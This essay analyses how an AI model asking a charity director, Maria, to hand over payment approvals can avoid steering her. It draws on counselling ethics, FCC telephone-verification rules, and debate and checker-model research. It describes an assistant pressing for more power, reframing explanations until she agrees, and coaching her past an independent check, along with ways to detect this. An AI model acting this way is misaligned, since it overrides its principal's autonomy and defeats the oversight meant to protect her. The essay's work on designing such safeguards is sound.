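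For Maria's assistant, a donor who gives the charity £10 a month could take the waitress's role. If Maria were about to pay a fraudulent invoice, the donor would want the assistant to warn her, repeatedly if necessary. But the donor would probably be content for Maria to decide who picks the plumbers, and might be alarmed to learn that the assistant had been trying to persuade her to let it choose. The test only works if the imagined judge has nothing to gain, so the assistant's developer can't be the judge.

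A counsellor who chooses equipoise still has to avoid steering by accident. Miller recommends a "decisional balance", in which the counsellor explores the advantages and disadvantages of each option with equal care. Maria's might look like this:

| | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present arrangement | Staff know the suppliers, and Maria sees every payment | Approvals take her several hours a week, and the charity may be paying too much |
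| Accept the handover | Maria saves time, and prices may fall | Staff lose touch with the suppliers, and a bad choice could go unnoticed |

Besides filling in all four boxes, the counsellor has to balance what they ask about, which answers they ask the client to expand on, what they praise, and what they put in the summary. Counsellors use these same tools to steer clients in motivational interviewing, and Miller thinks they learn how to avoid steering from research on it.

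Giving the pros and cons equal attention may still affect the decision. Miller (2013), in *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?*, summarises a review of the research. Going through the pros and cons either had no benefit for people who hadn't yet decided to change or made them less committed to changing. It tended to strengthen commitment in people who had already decided, perhaps because they defended their decision.

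If handovers worked the same way, the exercise would make an undecided Maria a little more likely to keep things as they are. That is fairly safe, because if she refuses by mistake, she can accept next month. But handing over a charity's payments isn't much like giving up a habit. Miller also found "curiously little" experimental evidence on whether a decisional balance helps people choose or spares them regret when the counsellor is neutral, so the case for using it then is mostly ethical.

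### Selling, consent and good intentions

Miller and Rollnick think it is unethical to use motivational interviewing to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get people to consent to research. They say the change it encourages must be in the client's own interest, not that of another person, service or organisation. Miller later added that counsellors should be neutral when a client is deciding whether to adopt children, join a clinical trial or donate a kidney.

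A handover resembles each of the forbidden uses in some way. The assistant is a product, its developer may earn more if Maria relies on it more, and the assistant is asking for her consent. Miller and Rollnick's rule would therefore prohibit the assistant from drawing out and reinforcing her arguments for the handover, even if it was gentle and she enjoyed the conversation. Miller (2012), in *Comments on “MI in Equipoise”*, observes that salespeople don't worry about such things, and that they want to influence the customer's decision and may not care whether the customer knows how they do it.

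Even if the assistant sincerely believes the handover would be good for Maria, and so doesn't think it is selling anything, its sincerity isn't a sufficient safeguard. *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (Black and Forsberg, 2020) illustrates why with an imagined cancer specialist, trained in motivational interviewing, who thinks another round of chemotherapy would be best for a patient. The specialist means well but may be wrong, and the method will help steer the patient towards the treatment either way.

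Suppose that the specialist is right, but the patient has made an informed decision to stop treatment. Compassion seems to be a reason to steer the patient, and respect for the patient's autonomy is a reason not to. Practitioners of motivational interviewing are supposed to have both attitudes, but Black and Forsberg point out that this doesn't tell them which should take priority. Respect for what people want also isn't enough by itself, since a bookmaker could respect a thrill-seeker's wishes while encouraging a run of ruinous bets.

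Miller and Rollnick also argue that the method works only if the change fits the client's own goals or values. Black and Forsberg find this implausible. A counsellor can reinforce any remark, including one that reveals little about what the client cares about, and may crowd out good reasons on the other side. If Maria jokes that she would love never to see another invoice, the assistant can build on the joke for ten minutes, and she may talk at length about invoices without mentioning her staff.

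Black and Forsberg think motivational interviewing is often justified in HIV care, for example to help people keep taking medicine that protects both them and others, and that the benefits there can outweigh some risk of manipulation. But they want the decision about when to use it to be based on facts outside the method, and not left to individual practitioners. The risk would be harder to justify for Maria, because the benefit is a few hours a week and the assistant weighing it against her autonomy would be the same one that is asking for her powers.

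### What Maria's assistant would do

Together, Rogers's distinction, Weil's two surviving rules and Miller's advice on equipoise would change what the assistant does at each point in the conversation.

1. **Before proposing anything**, it asks Maria what, if anything, she would like to change about the payments. She might say that late invoices are the real nuisance, which the handover wouldn't fix. Wolff and Jung cite a study of genetic counselling in which both sides knew what the other mainly wanted to discuss in only 26 per cent of sessions, so this question is worth asking.
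2. **When it makes the proposal**, it presents the handover alongside the other options, including the present arrangement. It doesn't describe the present arrangement as a problem unless Maria has.
3. **When it explains**, it gives her the facts that matter on each side. The £4,000 that the charity overpaid its plumbers belongs in the explanation, and so does the likelihood that her staff will lose touch with them.
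4. **When it checks her understanding**, it can be as directive as it likes about the terms. The limit is £5,000 whatever Maria thinks of it. It corrects the same mistakes that it would if it stood to gain from a refusal.
5. **When she is in two minds**, it responds to both. If she says that she would like more free time but worries about her staff, it repeats both points and asks about both. Asking only what she would do with the free time would be motivational interviewing.
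6. **If she refuses**, it makes sure that it has understood her reason and records her decision. It doesn't ask what would change her mind, because that invites her to come up with arguments for the handover.
7. **If she accepts**, it doesn't congratulate her. It asks what she expects to give up, and makes it as easy for her to reconsider as it would have been after a refusal.
8. **Afterwards**, it leaves the subject alone unless she raises it or the facts change. A new reason for the assistant to want the handover doesn't count as a change in the facts.

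Most of this takes little effort. The sixth step is probably the hardest for a helpful assistant, because asking what would change someone's mind is often a good way to understand them. If Maria's reason is unclear, the assistant could ask what matters most to her in the decision, which leaves her free to argue either way.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Critics of nondirectiveness say that nobody can achieve it. Two of their reasons, according to *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations*, are that counsellors and clients don't meet as equals and that the way a counsellor frames a risk can unintentionally steer a client. In 1991 the geneticist Angus Clarke argued that nondirective counselling about prenatal tests was "inevitably a sham", because merely offering the test suggests that people ought to consider it.

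Clarke's point applies to Maria. By offering to choose the suppliers, the assistant has already suggested that someone other than her staff should do it, and careful wording afterwards can't entirely undo this. But the assistant can make the offer once and accept her answer.

Steering is also a matter of degree. A counsellor who makes two evaluative statements in a consultation steers less than one who makes ten. Even if no counsellor avoids such statements entirely, we can still expect counsellors to limit them, just as we expect judges to hear both sides although they can't rid themselves of every prejudice.

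Wolff and Jung accept that counsellors always influence clients, and think the kind of influence matters more. They regard encouraging a client to explore their own experience as a proper part of the job, and encouraging a particular conclusion as a failure to respect the client's autonomy. Maria's assistant could press her quite hard to think about a normal week after the handover, as long as it pressed her equally hard to think about a normal week without the handover.

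The more serious difficulty is knowing whether the assistant has succeeded. Rogers wrote in 1942 that counsellors generally tend to think of themselves as nondirective, and he turned out to misjudge himself in the same way. People are poor judges of other counselling skills too. Miller and a colleague gave 22 probation officers a two-day course in motivational interviewing, and the officers came away believing they had become much better at it. But when recordings of their work were scored on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant competent, their average was 3.6 before the course, 3.8 just after it and 3.9 a few months later.

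In a later trial with 140 professionals, Miller and colleagues found that a workshop alone didn't make the average participant competent, but a workshop followed by coaching or feedback on recordings did. Staying neutral is a different skill, but counsellors probably need the same kind of help to learn it, because they can't notice their own bias.

Selective listening is easier to check for in an AI assistant, because its conversations are usually already in writing. Suppose that over many conversations, principals give 400 reasons for a handover and 600 against. If the assistant asks them to say more about 300 of the reasons for and 450 of the reasons against, it has followed up 75 per cent of each. If it follows up 300 of each, the totals are equal, but it has followed up 75 per cent of the reasons for and only 50 per cent of the reasons against. A developer could compare these rates without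 settling what manipulation is. The comparison would miss some kinds of steering, such as a warmer tone, but it would reveal selective listening that a person reading one transcript would overlook.

### When people want advice

Another objection is that people often want advice, which a nondirective counsellor won't give. Rogers quoted a young minister learning the method who wondered whether it was right to leave a person helpless "when you might show him the way out". *“Respect for Autonomy” in Genetic Counseling* similarly argues that counsellors who understand autonomy only as a right not to be interfered with may let clients make poorly informed or badly reasoned decisions. It suggests that a right to the best possible process for deciding may serve clients better.

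In *‘It’s a nightmare’*, an interview study about genome sequencing for children, German and Swiss geneticists reported that parents frequently asked them, "What would you do?" Some never answered. Others answered if the parents seemed very helpless, or told them what other parents had chosen. Telling parents what others chose may not be neutral, since people often take a common choice as a recommendation. An assistant that told Maria what most charities do would likewise be encouraging her to do the same.

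*Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* describes role-playing exercises in which participants thought guidance was crucial when they played patients, but were reluctant to offer any when they played professionals. Some participants also said that in real consultations they openly steered parents away from having children with Down syndrome, because families got so little support. They meant well, but a parent who asked for guidance might not have wanted to be steered.

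Culture also affects how clients respond to nondirective counselling. Mariya Al Hinai, who practises in Oman, writes in NSGC's *Rethinking Nondirectiveness* (2026) that clients often ask for guidance and may see strict neutrality as a lack of support. Many make decisions with their families or consult religious authorities, and for them asking an expert can be a way to exercise autonomy. Al Hinai proposes finding out how much guidance each client wants, then basing that guidance on the client's values rather than the counsellor's.

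This seems right and is compatible with most of what Rogers wanted. Wolff and Jung say it is a misunderstanding to turn nondirectiveness into a rule that counsellors must never reveal an opinion, and that counsellors sometimes have to confront clients with facts. A nondirective assistant can also still care whether Maria understands, so it doesn't have to be the indifferent explainer that Byrnes worried about.

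But Maria's assistant has less freedom to give advice than Al Hinai does, because it would be recommending itself. If Maria asks what it would do, it can say that the handover probably suits a charity that cares most about saving the director's time, while the present arrangement suits one that cares most about its staff knowing the suppliers. This advice lets her supply the values. If she still wants someone to tell her which to choose, the assistant should suggest that she ask her treasurer, or the director of another charity who has tried such a handover.

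## Separating the one who explains from the one who checks

Maria's assistant explains the handover, writes the questions, marks her answers and may gain if she says yes. The simplest way to separate these roles is to have someone with no stake in her decision write the questions and mark her answers. American telephone companies have worked under a rule like this for more than 20 years. Their record shows how such a rule can be written and how salespeople get around it.

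### The telephone verifier

After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, Americans could choose a long-distance telephone company separately from their local one. Some long-distance companies began switching customers without permission, a practice that became known as slamming. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, processed 20,475 slamming complaints in 1997, according to its *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025).

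A telephone company, or carrier, therefore needs proof that a customer has agreed to switch. It can get a signed letter, or have the customer call an automated line. It can also use a third-party verifier, who speaks to the customer after the salesperson has finished. The eCFR's *Miscellaneous Rules Relating to Common Carriers*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out who may do this job:

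- The carrier and its marketing agent must not own, manage, control or direct the verifier.
- The verifier must have no financial incentive to confirm the switch.
- The verifier must work in a physically separate place.
- A salesperson who connects the customer to the verifier must then leave the call.

The verifier has to confirm who the customer is, that they have authority over the account, and that they want to switch. The verifier may not promote the carrier's services and must speak the language used in the sales call. The carrier keeps a recording of the whole verification for at least two years.

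Each condition addresses a different pressure. A verifier who earned a commission would have the same motive as the salesperson, and one who sat at the next desk might want to help a colleague. If the salesperson stayed on the line, the customer might find it awkward to back out. Maria's assistant could similarly pass her to an outside checker and leave the conversation.

These conditions still let the carrier choose the verifier, and a verification firm that refused to confirm many switches might not be chosen again. So even a firm that gets no bonus for confirming switches may prefer a high pass rate.

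Customers could also pass the check without understanding what they were agreeing to. Some carriers described the change as an "upgrade" or a combined bill, so customers could say yes to the verifier while believing they were staying with their old company. In rules published in the Federal Register (2008), the FCC began requiring verifiers to confirm that customers understood they were changing carriers.

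But a customer could confirm this just by saying yes. A teach-back would have asked the customer which company would send the next bill.

So even a recorded yes could prove little. When 15 customers complained that U.S. Telecom Long Distance had switched them without permission, the company produced a verification recording for each. FCC staff reviewed the recordings and found that the company had broken the rules, because switching carriers is different from changing one's service.

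### How salespeople beat the verifier

The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2017) describes much cruder abuses. Salespeople apparently pretended to be calling about a parcel so that they could record people's voices, and the carriers then apparently edited the recordings into fake verifications. The FCC received almost 8,000 complaints about slamming and unauthorised charges in 2015 and 2016.

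Other salespeople left the verifier alone and coached the customer beforehand. One told a customer that her current company was being taken over, then told her to say yes to every question. Another falsely claimed that the new carrier was part of AT&T. The verifier was going to say that the two companies were unconnected, so the salesperson told the customer in advance that this was a technicality the FCC required. An honest verifier reading an accurate script could not correct the false claim, because the salesperson had already taught the customer to ignore the one sentence that would have exposed it.

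Customers also said that the verification recordings contained none of the false statements from the sales calls. A regulator who listened only to these recordings would have heard a polite, independent person asking fair questions and a customer agreeing to everything.

The FCC tightened the rule in 2018 for these reasons, and its announcement in the Federal Register (2018) describes three relevant changes. First, a material misrepresentation on the sales call makes the customer's consent invalid, even if the verification looks sound and the salesperson didn't mean to mislead. Second, when a customer makes a credible allegation, the carrier has to produce persuasive evidence against it, since the carrier holds the scripts and training materials. Third, a carrier that the FCC penalises for abusing verification may not use it for five years.

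The FCC decided not to require carriers to record their sales calls. It agreed that recordings would help settle disputes, but accepted the industry's evidence that recording and storing so many calls would be expensive when few led to complaints. The argument about expense hardly applies to an AI assistant, because its explanations are already text.

In July 2025 the FCC proposed abolishing the verification rule, along with the other detailed methods of proving consent. Carriers would instead follow their own procedures that were "reasonably designed" to verify consent. In a dispute, they would need clear and convincing evidence that they had followed those procedures and had not misled the customer. The FCC argued that the existing rules were cumbersome and that slamming had almost disappeared, since it had received no complaints in 2025 that described a slam. The verification rule was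 still in force on 4 June 2026, according to the eCFR.

The fall in complaints is weak evidence that verifiers worked. Far fewer people now buy long-distance service separately, so there are fewer customers to slam. The rule also doesn't cover mobile or internet telephone services, and the FCC notes that many recent complaints concerned unauthorised switches to these. The abuses are better evidence, and they suggest that an independent check fails when nobody watches the explanation that comes before it.

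### Organ donors and mortgage borrowers

A telephone verifier reads out questions and may not advise anyone. Two other systems use a checker who knows the subject.

A living kidney donor has an operation they don't need in order to benefit another patient. The transplant team wants to help that patient, so it has a conflict of interest when it asks for the donor's consent. Since 2007, federal rules have required American hospitals that perform these transplants to provide an independent living donor advocate, or a team of them. The advocate must not be routinely involved in transplants, but must understand donation, medical ethics, informed consent and the pressure that families can put on a donor. The advocate's duties include advising donors, protecting their interests and respecting their decisions.

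An advocate does much more than a verifier. An advocate can ask a hesitant donor what would happen at home if they said no, and can explain a risk the surgeon passed over. But the hospital usually employs the advocate, so the advocate's independence comes mostly from the duties of the job.

Jennifer Steel and colleagues surveyed 120 advocates for *A national survey of independent living donor advocates* (2012). They found considerable variation in how hospitals selected and trained advocates and in what the advocates did, and called for guidelines. A donor's protection could therefore depend on the hospital. Because the survey questioned only advocates, it can't show whether donors with an advocate understood more or felt freer to refuse.

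Spain gives the job to notaries, public officials with legal training. Under Law 5/2019, a mortgage borrower has to visit a notary at least a day before signing. The borrower chooses the notary and pays nothing for the visit. The notary checks that the bank delivered the documents on time, explains the particular clauses, answers questions and gives the borrower a test. The notary can't authorise the loan if the borrower misses this visit or the bank can't show that it sent the documents on time.

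The separate day is sensible because a borrower who discovers a problem at the signing may feel pressure to go ahead, with the removal van already booked and the seller sitting across the table.

The Spanish test has weaknesses too. The law says it covers the documents the borrower received and the information the bank supplied, and someone could answer questions about these correctly without being able to work out what a rise in interest rates would cost. The notary's record also counts in court as evidence that the borrower received advice and said they understood, so the bank has a reason to want it whatever the borrower has learned. The notary does the preliminary work for free but earns a fee from the bank when the loan is signed.

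| | Telephone verifier | Donor advocate | Spanish notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Usually the carrier | The hospital | The borrower |
| Possible interest in a yes | Keeping the carrier's business | Loyalty to the hospital | The fee for the loan deed |
| May give advice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge required | The script | Donation, ethics and family pressure | Law and loan contracts |

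Each of the three has some interest of its own. The verifier has the strictest rule about money but is the least able to help, while the notary knows a great deal but is paid only if the deal goes through. Maria would do best to combine features of all three by choosing a checker whose pay doesn't depend on her answer, who knows enough to advise her, and who meets her on a different day from the assistant.

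### A second model as the checker

A second AI model could receive the terms of the handover, question Maria without the first assistant present, and mark her answers. It could start within seconds and would cost almost nothing.

The second model should write its own questions. In the headphones experiment, a neutral model favoured the sponsored product because another model had chosen what to ask. Similarly, if the assistant wrote the questions and left out what the staff know about the suppliers, the second model could mark every answer fairly without detecting the omission.

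The second model should also read the assistant's explanation. The telephone verifiers never heard the sales call, so they couldn't know that a salesperson had told the customer to ignore them. The second model can read a month of conversation and look for a sentence such as "You'll get some standard questions, just say you're happy with the terms."

If both models come from the same developer, they may make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers, so using a checker from another developer helps only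 partly.

Suppose the assistant leaves an important drawback out of 20 proposals in every 100. If the checker misses a fifth of these omissions, regardless of why the assistant made them, 4 get through. Now suppose the assistant and the checker share a blind spot that accounts for half the omissions. The checker misses all 10 of those and a fifth of the other 10, so 12 get through, three times as many as before, even though it is just as good at catching ordinary omissions.

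The two models may also share an interest. The developer may earn more when Maria accepts, whichever of its models asks the questions. Several developers' models already favor their own company over its rivals. A model may also judge a copy of itself leniently, as GPT-4o did when it rated products that it believed used ChatGPT. And if the developer trained both models to finish tasks with few interruptions, both will tend to treat Maria's approvals as interruptions to avoid.

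A second model from the same developer could still catch a misstated limit or a leading question. It is least useful for drawbacks that neither model rates as important, which is where Maria most needs help.

### A model that argues against the handover

For the telephone rules, the FCC considered a checker with the opposite interest, the customer's old carrier, which has every reason to find out whether the customer really wants to leave. The FCC nevertheless banned old carriers from checking the switch requests they received, partly because it feared that they would delay the switch or try to win the customer back. In 2017 it asked whether to let them ask a few narrow questions, with no marketing, and in 2018 it decided not to.

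AI makes it easy to create an opponent. The charity could have one model argue for the handover and another argue against it, with Maria as the judge. The second model could strengthen its case by pointing out whatever the first had left out, so it would have a reason to bring up the staff.

Alignment researchers call this idea debate, and have tested it against "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports one such test with people. Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, with help from experts who could. A lone expert argued for the right answer only half the time. Judges were right 74 per cent of the time with one expert and 84 per cent with two experts on opposite sides, and the discussions with two experts were about a third shorter.

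When the researchers compared human experts with weaker AI advocates, debate worked better with the more skilful human advocates, but consultancy worked worse. If that pattern holds, the more persuasive an assistant is, the riskier it is to rely on its explanation alone and the more useful it is to have an opponent challenge it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with a debate and 60 per cent without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues turned to topics on which judges already had opinions. People who heard two opposed AI advisers judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4 to 10 per cent more accurately than people who heard one.

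Debate doesn't always help. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that two rounds of opposing arguments didn't improve people's answers to hard reading questions. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single advocate on every kind of task they tried, but when the judge had all the information, it wasn't reliably better than letting the judge answer alone. An opponent seems most useful when the advocates know things the judge doesn't, which is the case with Maria and her assistant's forecasts.

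Unlike all these questions, the question of whether Maria should hand over her payments may not have a correct answer. She could learn from a debate whether the forecast of better prices is sound. But the debate could also make her decision depend on whichever points the models argue best, and a skilful opponent could talk her out of a handover she would have been glad of.

I would therefore limit the opponent's job. 

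### Someone the principal chooses

Maria could also ask a person, such as her treasurer, who knows the charity, has no commission to lose and can tell whether she is trying to end an awkward conversation. She can admit to the treasurer that she stopped reading halfway through.

But the treasurer may have interests too. A treasurer who is tired of chasing late invoices might welcome the handover, while the member of staff who picks the plumbers might fear it. Both can give an opinion, but neither should mark the check. A trustee who has nothing to do with payments, or the director of another charity, would be better.

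Maria has to choose the checker herself. If the assistant recommended three, it could pick suitable people who tend to say yes, and everything it told her about them could still be true.

### Six rules for an assistant on its own

Often nobody else will be available, and the assistant will have to run the check itself. Six rules would make this fairer.

1. **Fix the questions beforehand.** The assistant writes the questions and the answer key before it explains anything, and saves them where it can't change them. It writes several questions on each point, so that a second attempt doesn't repeat the first.
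2. **Ask them after a yes as well as a no.** Checking only refusals produces extra acceptances even when every correction is honest. It is better still to ask the questions before the principal gives an answer.
3. **Count a reasoned no as a pass.** The record has three possible results: understood and accepted, understood and refused, and not understood. The developer gives the assistant the same credit for the first two.
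4. **Limit the rounds.** The assistant explains a point at most twice. If the principal still has it wrong, she keeps her powers and the check ends.
5. **Keep every version of the explanation.** This includes drafts that the assistant wrote and didn't show her, since it could otherwise try out a dozen framings in private and send the most persuasive.
6. **Let a refusal stand.** The assistant doesn't raise the proposal again unless the principal asks or someone else agrees that the facts have changed.

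The sixth could be modeled on the telephone rules. A customer can ask their local company for a "freeze". Under the eCFR, nobody can then change the customer's carrier until the customer gives that company express consent. A new carrier's claim that the customer has agreed isn't enough. Maria could have a similar setting that blocks any transfer of powers until she lifts it herself, outside her conversations with the assistant. The setting would need policing, because the FCC found that when a freeze stopped one company from switching customers, the company billed them anyway.

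The rules protect against different failures.

| Rule | Treating a refusal as confusion | Reworking the explanation until she agrees | Coaching her to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the questions beforehand | Partly: it can't add "believes the forecast" to the key after she refuses | No | Yes |
| Ask after a yes as well as a no | Yes | Partly: a refusal no longer triggers extra explanation | No |
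| Count a reasoned no as a pass | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit the rounds | No | Yes | Partly |
| Keep every version | Partly: others can review its marking | Yes, if someone reads them | Yes, if someone reads them |
| Let a refusal stand | Yes | Yes | No |

In Maria's case, the assistant would first save its questions. One is what her staff might lose, and another is what would happen if an electrician sent a bill for £4,900 and a second for £300 the next day. She says the assistant would ask her, because the total is over £5,000. The assistant explains that the limit applies to each bill separately, then tries a different example, which she gets right.

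Then she refuses, because she wants her staff to keep their knowledge of the suppliers. The assistant records "understood and refused", with her reason, and goes back to preparing payments for her to approve. If she had accepted, she would have faced the same questions, including the one about her staff.

Limiting the number of rounds makes a large difference if the assistant would otherwise keep trying. If each framing has a 15 per cent chance of getting a yes from Maria, two framings would get her agreement 28 per cent of the time, and ten would get it about 80 per cent of the time. If the assistant accepted her first refusal, the chance would stay at 15 per cent.

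The six rules have a serious gap. An assistant could follow them all and still choose an easy trial, or show Maria only her staff's mistakes. She would understand everything she saw. An opponent or a knowledgeable friend is better protection, because either can ask for evidence the assistant didn't offer.

The assistant also has to follow the rules when it is inclined not to. The fifth rule supports the others because saved questions and explanations let someone else check whether the assistant followed them.

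### Cost, delay and a checker who knows too little

Independent checks take time, and telephone companies have long complained about this. When the FCC asked in 2003 whether verifiers should have to explain more, some carriers replied that it would make customers anxious and discourage them from switching. Their complaint was self-interested but reasonable, because a tiresome enough check leads people to leave things as they are.

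If a trustee spends an hour on the check and the handover saves Maria four hours a week, the charity gets the time back within days. If the handover is delayed by a week, she spends another four hours approving payments, which she was doing anyway. The effort put into a check should grow with the amount of power being handed over and the difficulty of getting it back, so an hour's check would be absurd for a £20 subscription that she can cancel tomorrow.

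An organisation with thousands of handovers could have a second model check them all and a person review a sample. Suppose the person reviews one in ten at random and always recognises coaching. If an assistant coaches 20 principals, the reviewer has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one of those cases. Real reviewers would miss some, but an assistant that coached habitually would still risk being caught, even with a small sample.

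Verifiers' ignorance is a harder problem. The telephone companies warned that customers would ask about things verifiers couldn't explain, such as the different kinds of long-distance call. According to the 2008 Federal Register notice, verifiers who couldn't answer a question generally offered either to stop so that the customer could talk to the salesperson, or to finish and leave the question until later. Customers who chose to finish might think they could still change their minds after hearing the answer, so the FCC told verifiers to warn them that completing the check would authorise the switch.

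Maria's checker should be stricter and leave the check open until she has her answer. If she asks how to take her powers back and the trustee doesn't know, the trustee can ask the assistant in writing, and Maria can read the reply without the assistant in the conversation. The trustee, not the assistant, then decides whether the reply answers her question.

A trustee can also know too little to notice that a question is missing. Someone who has never worked with the suppliers might not think to ask about the staff. The opposing model is useful here, even in the narrower job of listing drawbacks, omissions and alternatives for the trustee to raise. It can provide a lot of information about handovers without taking part in deciding whether Maria has passed.
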